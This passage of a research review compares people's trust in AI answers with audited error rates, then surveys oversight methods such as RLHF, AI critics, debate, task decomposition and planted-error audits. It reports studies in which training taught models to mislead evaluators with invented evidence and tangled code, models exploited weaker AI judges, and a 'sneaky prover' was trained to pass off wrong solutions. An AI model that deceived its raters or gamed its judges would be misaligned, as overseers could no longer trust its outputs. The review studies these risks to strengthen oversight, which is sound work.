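where pᵢ is her confidence in answer i and n is the number of answers. A woman who says that AI is right half the time, but whose confidence in ten typical answers averages 76%, expects five of them to be right by one reckoning and 7.6 by the other. It would be easy to make this mistake. She may know that half of the answers are wrong, but each one she reads seems to make sense and she has no particular reason to think that it is among the wrong ones.

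This explanation fits the confidence figures in the film experiments best, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not ask participants how often AI was right in general. Participants might have said 76%, in which case they had no general doubt to forget. Researchers could settle this by asking the same people for both figures about the same assistant and the same kind of question.

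For now, the most likely explanation is that general doubts mostly affect whether people use a chatbot and whether they routinely check its answers, and have less effect on how much they believe an answer they have read and decided not to check.

Trust in particular answers, including whether people act on them, therefore matters more than general attitudes toward AI for the harm done by wrong answers. It is also the only kind of trust that researchers can compare directly with an audited error rate, because a confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 10% are on the same scale, while a rating of "somewhat accurate" is not. General attitudes matter more for the mistake of ignoring correct answers. A person who avoids chatbots because she distrusts them will not act on their wrong answers, but she will also miss the right ones, and no experiment that shows her an answer will measure that loss.

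## Which remedies bring trust closer to accuracy

If people already doubt AI in general but don't apply that doubt to the answer they are reading, reminding them that AI makes mistakes should do little, and pointing out the doubtful answers should help more. Researchers have tested both, along with explanations, fact-checking buttons and sessions in which people look for an assistant's faults.

These experiments also test explanations for the gap between trust and accuracy. If readers judge answers better when they can see where a model was uncertain, then not showing that uncertainty contributed to the gap. A remedy's failure is weaker evidence, because the remedy may have been too weak to correct a real cause, or readers may not have read it. Success can also mislead, because a frightening enough warning would reduce overtrust whatever its cause. It therefore matters whether people become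 better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious of every answer.

### Less trust or better judgment

A warning can bring a reader's average trust in line with an assistant's accuracy without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader accepts 95% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones, or 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones. After a warning, she accepts only 80% of each, or 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate now matches the assistant's accuracy, but she rejects twelve more right answers and only three more wrong ones, and 80% of the answers she accepts are right, the same as before.

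Now suppose that marking the doubtful answers leads her to accept 90% of all the right answers and 50% of all the wrong ones. She then accepts nine fewer wrong answers and only four fewer right ones.

If an assistant's error rate is e, a warning that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points costs

(1 − e) / e

right answers for each wrong one avoided. That is four when 20% of answers are wrong and 19 when 5% are. General warnings therefore become a worse bargain as assistants improve, unless wrong answers do far more harm than right ones do good.

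### Disclaimers and warning labels

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Germany tested a similar notice. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation on the subject with a chatbot called ChatAI. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

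The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed an attention check, but excluding those who failed did not change the result. Participants' existing attitudes toward chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

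It is unclear whether the disclaimer should have lowered trust, because everything in the conversation was correct and a more effective disclaimer would have made people doubt true information.

More specific warnings have had some effect on opinions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to GPT-4o about a real quarrel, and the researchers had instructed the model to take the person's side. Some people saw no banner above the chat, some saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of the warning added a sentence about the harm this can do.

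The plain banner had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their trust in its morals by a little more. But neither warning significantly changed how far people thought they had been in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, but the contrast may be less sharp. The estimated fall in how right people felt was 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as the fall in performance trust, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2. The experiment does show that any benefit was small, even from a banner that stayed on screen throughout and described exactly what the chatbot was doing.

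### Showing where an answer is doubtful

Steyvers and colleagues estimated that readers would judge answers more accurately if a model's wording matched its confidence. The exact words also seem to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

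Another approach is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to compare three pairs of cars and decide which car in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length. Participants used a search tool based on GPT-3, an old model. The tool was usually right on the first two comparisons. On the third, its first reply was likely to contain a wrong measurement to which the model had given a low probability.

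One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the third comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours. All three groups did about equally well on the easy comparisons.

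Most of the improvement came from people querying the tool again. Among those who began by asking it for the whole comparison, 2 of the 19 without highlighting made a useful follow-up query on either of the last two questions. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the second question, where the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Yet the three groups' ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly.

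The conditions were unusually favourable. Spatharioti and colleagues had chosen a question on which the model's errors came with low confidence. They had also given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that question, so anyone who asked again could get the right figures, whereas an ordinary assistant might have repeated the mistake.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested a harder case, without selecting answers whose uncertainty was a good guide to their accuracy. They gave 192 people with degrees who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole response, others saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and others saw each uncertain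 word highlighted in red.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading of uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right. The shading raised agreement with right and wrong answers by almost the same amount, the reverse of the warning's effect in the example above. People who saw scores for each step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. They may have felt that the diagram meant the answer had already been checked.

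Marking doubtful words made people agree more, perhaps because everything left unmarked looked safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Some methods look for claims that change when a model answers the same question several times. If the model repeats a false claim every time, these methods give it a low uncertainty, so it goes unmarked.

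People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

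In a larger experiment, the same team showed each of 5,151 American users one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Many participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

In one experiment, participants rated the accuracy of AI answers on a five-point scale. Answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The labels were arbitrary, yet they changed ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. A confidence label can therefore help only if it is accurate, and even then this experiment suggests the benefit would be small.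 However, participants saw a screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the label.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Explanations might help readers by giving them something to check. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, high-school graduates judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems. A fifth of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw either the raw reasoning that the model, DeepSeek R1, had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

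| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Only the arguments for and against an answer clearly made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only these arguments improved people's judgment. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because raw reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones just as well, by making them accept more of the right ones. Each group had 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between accepting 54% and 47% of them could easily be due to chance.

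People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI's answer 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, although it came with the highest acceptance of wrong answers. They rated raw reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A possible reason is that raw reasoning is sometimes visibly muddled when the model has difficulty with a question, and a tidy argument written afterwards hides the muddle.

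Counterarguments may also make people doubt answers they know. On problems that participants said they could solve at once, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw arguments for and against it. On problems they might have solved with more time, those who saw only the answer were right 47% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw both sides. These figures are rough because they come from small groups split three ways.

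### A button that checks the answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people would use a fact-checking tool and whether it would make them more skeptical. They told 477 participants they would help test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. According to McVerry, one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

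Liao and Sundar attribute the greater trust in the more conversational assistant mentioned earlier to its style, which makes people less likely to think of machines as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They call this belief the negative machine heuristic. When it doesn't come to mind, people lose a reason to be wary.

The researchers also varied how participants could check the answers. Some had no way to check, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to click it, and the rest had to click it before going on. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

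People who choose to click may already be more suspicious, so their lower trust does not prove that the button caused it. The compulsory version avoids this problem. But because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether people who clicked got better at spotting errors or would have become more suspicious of correct answers too. The researchers knew which claims were false, but a company that adds such a button to a real assistant needs a source more reliable than the assistant, or the button will sometimes reassure people about errors.

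Reminding people to check answers seems to achieve little unless they have an easy way to check. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to check answers from AI search engines. People were more likely to check if they already doubted the information, and less likely if it came with highly credible sources.

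### Letting people search for faults

If users overtrust AI because they haven't examined it closely, encouraging them to look for problems should help. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations with it, mostly on everyday topics, and could flag anything they thought was wrong.

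On average, participants considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterward than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag a problem.

This may be rational. Participants often failed to find the faults they expected, and someone who expects ten faults and finds one has reason to think better of the chatbot. How much better depends on how good she is at finding faults. If she starts out 50% sure that the chatbot is seriously biased, and her questions would expose such a bias 80% of the time, finding none should lower her belief to about 17%. If her questions would expose it only 10% of the time, her belief should fall to about 47%.

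The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* gives little reason to hope that unguided testing by users would reduce overtrust. Participants tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and could miss subtler biases. Many treated a few trick questions as a personal audit. They also took a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability. The study concerned fairness as well as truth, so it doesn't show exactly how a search for factual errors would change trust.

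### Costs and causes

The most promising remedies give people information about the particular answer they are reading, and telling them whether it is right has the strongest effect. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants' trust in right and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation before they learned whether the answer was right, and by almost two standard deviations afterwards. Once they knew, the confidence and source labels no longer affected their trust. Highlighting can also work well if the model's uncertainty tends to be high when it is wrong and the reader can get a better answer by checking.

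Most of the time spent checking every AI answer is wasted. In another experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people used either an AI search tool or a conventional search engine to compare cars. They took about 1.6 minutes per question with the AI tool and 3.4 with the search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on easy questions, but on one question that the AI tended to get wrong, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

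Giving up the AI therefore took an extra 1.8 minutes per question and prevented 0.46 errors per hard question. If one question in five is hard, avoiding one wrong decision takes about 20 extra minutes (1.8 / (0.2 × 0.46)). If one in a hundred is hard, it takes about six and a half hours. Good highlighting reduces the extra time because people can focus on the doubtful answers.

It is less clear how many more right answers people reject as a result. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more right answers. Showing arguments for and against an answer may have a similar effect. Compared with the one-sided argument, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right ones by 6. This is worthwhile when half the answers are wrong, as they were in the experiment.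 If the same effects held for an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, readers would reject about 11 additional right answers for every additional wrong one.

The failure of general disclaimers counts against the idea that people overtrust AI because nobody has told them it makes mistakes. Participants who probed the AI had a reason to look for faults and still missed many that they expected, which fits the view that users lack knowledge.

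Liao and Sundar's experiment more directly supports the view that people mistake good writing for accuracy, because a more conversational style made false answers more credible. The highlighting results support part of this view. People who saw red numbers knew no more about cars than those who saw plain text, so some of the plain-text group's errors must have come from a display that made doubtful and reliable figures look alike.

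The effect of fact-checking buttons is harder to interpret, because someone who learns that an answer is false gains both knowledge of the subject and feedback on the assistant. If she lacked only knowledge, she should reject that answer but trust the next one, on a different subject, as much as before. Lower trust in the next answer would suggest that she had lacked feedback. Students in experiments by Jones and colleagues became less willing to follow an assistant after learning of its errors, which supports the view that missing feedback is part of the cause.

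None of these remedies tests whether audits and everyday impressions differ because they measure different things. Researchers could test this by showing some users the assistant's error rate on the kind of question they are asking and others its overall error rate, then comparing how closely each group's trust matches the accuracy of the answers they receive.

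## What follows for oversight of AI by people who are not experts

The harm from a wrong answer may stop with the user who believes it. But if a paid rater of AI answers believes it, the rating can become training data, and the next version of the assistant may give more answers like it. If raters miss errors for the same reasons as ordinary users, the gap between trust and audited error rates affects what AI models learn as well as what people believe.

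### How human ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns people's judgments into a score that a model learns to raise. It usually has four steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A person reads them and marks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the developers fit the scores so that P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
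4. They adjust the first model repeatedly so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the correct answers developers want, the ratings they collect from people with limited time, and the reward model, a cheaper imitation of those ratings that they use to train the language model. If raters tend to miss some kind of error, the reward model will probably miss it too.

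Suppose a rater notices polish more reliably than truth. In this invented example, she picks the polished answer 80% of the time when two answers differ only in polish, and the true answer 60% of the time when they differ only in truth. The reward model will then add ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 points for polish and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for truth. A polished false answer gets 1.39 and a plain true one gets 0.41, so she would prefer the false one about 73% of the time.

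Suppose half of the model's answers are true at the start and, independently, half are polished. Polishing all of them raises the average score by 0.69, while making all of them true raises it by only 0.20 and is probably much harder. If training polishes every answer and changes nothing else, raters who compare the new model's answers with the old one's will prefer the new ones about 65% of the time, even though half are still wrong.

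A true, polished answer still scores highest, so this training doesn't reward a model for withholding a correct answer it could give. But when the model can't answer a question correctly, it can raise its score only by sounding right.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), developers often replace human ratings with feedback from other AI models, which is cheaper but can be brittle. An AI rater that overrates polished answers would cause the same problem.

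### Did training on ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested this on two small models that are now old. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve contest problems. The researchers trained each model to earn a higher reward and had people judge its answers from before and after training.

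For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators' habit of trying two or three simple tests.

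The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had written an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
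|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing different questions. The evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first row and from 70% to 52% in the last row.

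After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote more tangled code, which the student evaluators found hard to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test they tried. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than training in general.

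Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of the effect may come from bugs in Wen and colleagues' code. The code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story, so it couldn't check the answer. When the model being trained couldn't find the answer either, it could improve only by sounding right. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

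Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which used Chatbot Arena choices. With the original flaws in place, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as in the original study. With full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and room to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall.

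They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would have noticed the better-trained model's errors more easily. A model that is right 72% of the time can still be very convincing when it is wrong.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They noted that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and must also cut them. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long references. This fairly describes many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer questions about it.

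The experiment is good evidence that training can make errors harder to detect when the judge can't check the facts, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive for models to mislead, and they write that such misleading behaviour has already occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback. A lay person who rates medical answers is in much the same position as a reward model without access to the story.

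### AI-written critiques

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that help people supervise AI on work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. Researchers usually test these methods on questions to which someone else knows the answer, because otherwise they couldn't check whether people's judgments were correct.

One method is to have a second model list the faults in an answer. The person then only has to decide whether each alleged fault is real, which may take less knowledge than finding it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do this for computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, recorded the changes, and then rated critiques of the altered programs. The researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings with RLHF.

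CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in programs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Plausible but mistaken critiques may also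 have led some contractors to give lower ratings.

The critic's main failure is inventing bugs. The more problems it lists, the more real ones it catches and the more it makes up. Contractors who edited the critic's draft were more thorough than contractors working alone and invented fewer bugs than the critic alone, so people can filter out some of the invented bugs. But these contractors were programmers, and a reader who can't program may have no way to reject an invented bug and could end up distrusting good code.

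Expert researchers have seen the same mixture of help and error. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at a large AI conference. Some survey respondents praised the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, while others complained of factual errors and misreadings.

### Debate between two models

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie when the opponent knows as much as the liar.

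*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result with human judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. In comparison sessions, a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

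Two later studies used factual questions on which many judges had mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical views. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for debates on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of their judges started with a false belief about the topic. Every question in the three studies had two possible answers.

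| Study | Right without help → with a debate | Right without help → with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate did better than a single adviser each time, partly because it helped judges keep correct views. In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued against a judge's correct view, the judge kept that view only 49% of the time.

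The 16-point gain in the 2026 result is less impressive than it sounds. The judges began at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they could have gained nine points by guessing at random after the debate. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which is too small to show that 58% is better than chance. Accuracy rose more, from 46% to 65%, when Carro and colleagues combined small groups' votes after a debate and weighted them by confidence.

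Debate works much less well when the judge cannot check the debaters' evidence. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. They point out that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would not be able to tell. Their questions also had answers that every careful reader of the story agreed on, unlike many questions about medicine or policy.

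It is hard to do better than accepting all of a good model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI, an old model called GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. Its answers were right 75% of the time. People who questioned the model got 69% right. Those who first read its arguments for both answers got 73%, mainly because they did better when the model was wrong. Neither group did better than if they had accepted all its answers.

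### Splitting work into checkable parts

A reader who can't judge a long program or argument as a whole may be able to judge it piece by piece. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 divide faulty programs into smaller functions and describe what each one does. The system chose useful divisions using records of which earlier ones had helped people make repairs.

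The researchers compared how well 30 programmers repaired the programs with and without this help. Non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63.3% of the divided ones, while experts improved from 56.7% to 90%. The time non-experts needed to reach a given standard fell from 40 minutes to 12.

The experiment's conditions were easier than those most overseers face. Every program contained an error, so the experiment measured how well people repaired known faults and did not test whether they would have noticed them. Participants could also run the code, and those classed as non-experts were students who could solve medium-difficulty programming problems.

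Dividing the work poorly can make errors harder to find, and people seem unable to tell in advance which division will help. Shown two ways to divide it, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 did so about 78% of the time. An AI would therefore choose how to divide the work, and an unhelpful or dishonest AI could choose a division that hides the error.

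In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 factual questions with GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right, and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had suggested they look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

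For each wrong answer, experts thought that at least one item on the checklist would help a lay person judge it correctly, but often fewer than half of the items would. People who use a checklist can therefore end up verifying details that are true and becoming more confident in a false conclusion.

### Answers that are easy to check

The last proposal changes how a model writes its answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The large model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the small model when it played a "helpful" prover, and for incorrect solutions that did so when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then trained the small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and repeated the cycle.

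Ideally, the small model accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one from any sneaky prover of the same kind. By the measures used for human readers, it would have no false alarms and a detection rate of 100%.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. But people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well at the end of its training as before it, and by then the prover solved considerably more problems.

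The model trained for legibility still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss a "legibility tax", and a company under competitive pressure might not accept it. Another worry is that the sneaky prover's errors became subtler with each round and people judged its solutions less accurately, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The method also needed training problems with known answers, which are scarce in the fields where lay people most need help.

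### Is checking easier than producing?

Supporters of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Most people, for example, can check a finished hard sudoku much faster than they can solve it. If AI can break a hard judgment into a series of such checks, people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

Critics reply that the help comes from the same sort of system as the answer. A critique or a debater's speech is also fluent text of unknown accuracy. A reader who couldn't judge the answer may be no better at judging the help, and may even become more confident, as the freelancers did.

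Khan and colleagues found evidence for both sides. When they selected more persuasive arguments for both debaters, AI judges chose the right answer more often, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the selection. But when they made lone advisers more persuasive, with no opponent to respond, the judges became less accurate.

Jones and colleagues further support the critics with their finding that true arguments had a smaller advantage over false ones when they came from an AI than when they came from people. They suggest this advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. But their advisers had no opponents, so the finding may not apply to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games. Debate did better than the other methods for a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every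 method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Debate has helped in training when the judge was a weaker AI. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Gemini model learned mathematics from the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge. When it trained without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance suffered. The judge stayed useful for much longer when a second model criticised the answers, but unless the researchers limited this critic, it could also learn to exploit the judge. No people took part, and human judges have different weaknesses.

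The results so far suggest that checking is easier when the help leads to something the judge can confirm herself, such as a quotation in the text, a test the program fails or a line of arithmetic. The most successful debates provided verified quotations, and the programmers could run the code they repaired. Help was least useful to people with questions on law and medicine, who mostly had to weigh one plausible explanation against another. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

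A decisive experiment would have to compare judges who get help with people who work alone and with simple acceptance of whatever the AI answers. As with general warnings, there is a trade-off between catching wrong answers and rejecting right ones. On questions with two possible answers, a judge beats simple acceptance only if she catches wrong answers at more than (1 − e) / e times the rate at which she rejects right ones, where e is the AI's error rate. This threshold rises as the error rate falls, so help that was worthwhile with a weak model may give worse results than simple acceptance with a better one.

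Researchers could give similar judges the same questions and helpers of increasing strength, including some trained to win whether or not they are right. The supporters are right if stronger helpers raise the detection rate without a matching rise in false alarms, and the critics are right if detection falls. Running the experiment with and without evidence that the judge can verify would show how much the result depends on that evidence. A final test would train one model on ratings made with help and another on ratings made without it, then audit both. McAleese and colleagues consider such a comparison ideal but found it too expensive.

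### Testing overseers with planted errors

Organisations can test their own human reviewers without waiting for that experiment. They can mix in answers they already know to be right or wrong and count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers catch.

An approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and approve 90. The first rejects exactly the ten wrong answers, a detection rate of 100%. The second rejects ten at random and catches one on average, a detection rate of about 10%. A company that reports "our reviewers approved 90% of answers" should therefore also report the detection rate and the share of right answers that reviewers rejected.

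With these figures it can also estimate how many errors get through. If reviewers reject a share R of ordinary answers, catch a share d of errors and wrongly reject a share a of right answers, rearranging the earlier formula for an imperfect grader gives the true error rate:

e = (R − a) / (d − a).

If reviewers reject 10% of ordinary answers, and tests show that they catch 40% of errors and wrongly reject 4% of right answers, the true error rate is about 17% ((0.10 − 0.04) / (0.40 − 0.04)), and about one in nine of the answers they approve is wrong. If reviewers reject right and wrong answers at the same rate, the error rate can't be calculated from their rejections.

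The tests need to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%.

The choice of errors matters even more. Crude planted errors would make reviewers look better than they are. McAleese and colleagues made their planted bugs subtler by asking contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than the natural bugs in the sample, but people had already caught all of the natural bugs once, so those were probably the easy ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes planting errors in papers automatically and keeping only the edits that left the paper able to compile.

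The best test items are probably the model's own wrong answers to questions with known answers, since these resemble in style and plausibility the errors reviewers will meet. An organisation should collect new ones whenever the model changes. If Wen and colleagues are right that training can make errors more convincing, a detection rate measured on last year's model may overstate the share of this year's errors that reviewers will catch. A model like the sneaky prover could supply harder items.

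Reviewers shouldn't know which items are tests, or they may check those more carefully than the rest. Telling them the results afterwards would give them feedback, which Jones and colleagues found people need before they stop relying on an unreliable assistant. Professionals should take the tests too, since they also miss many errors.

Planted errors can't show how well reviewers do on questions that no expert can answer, because nobody can say whether they were right to approve the AI's answers. The most an organisation can do is test its reviewers on the hardest questions with known answers, and they are likely to catch a smaller share of errors on harder ones.
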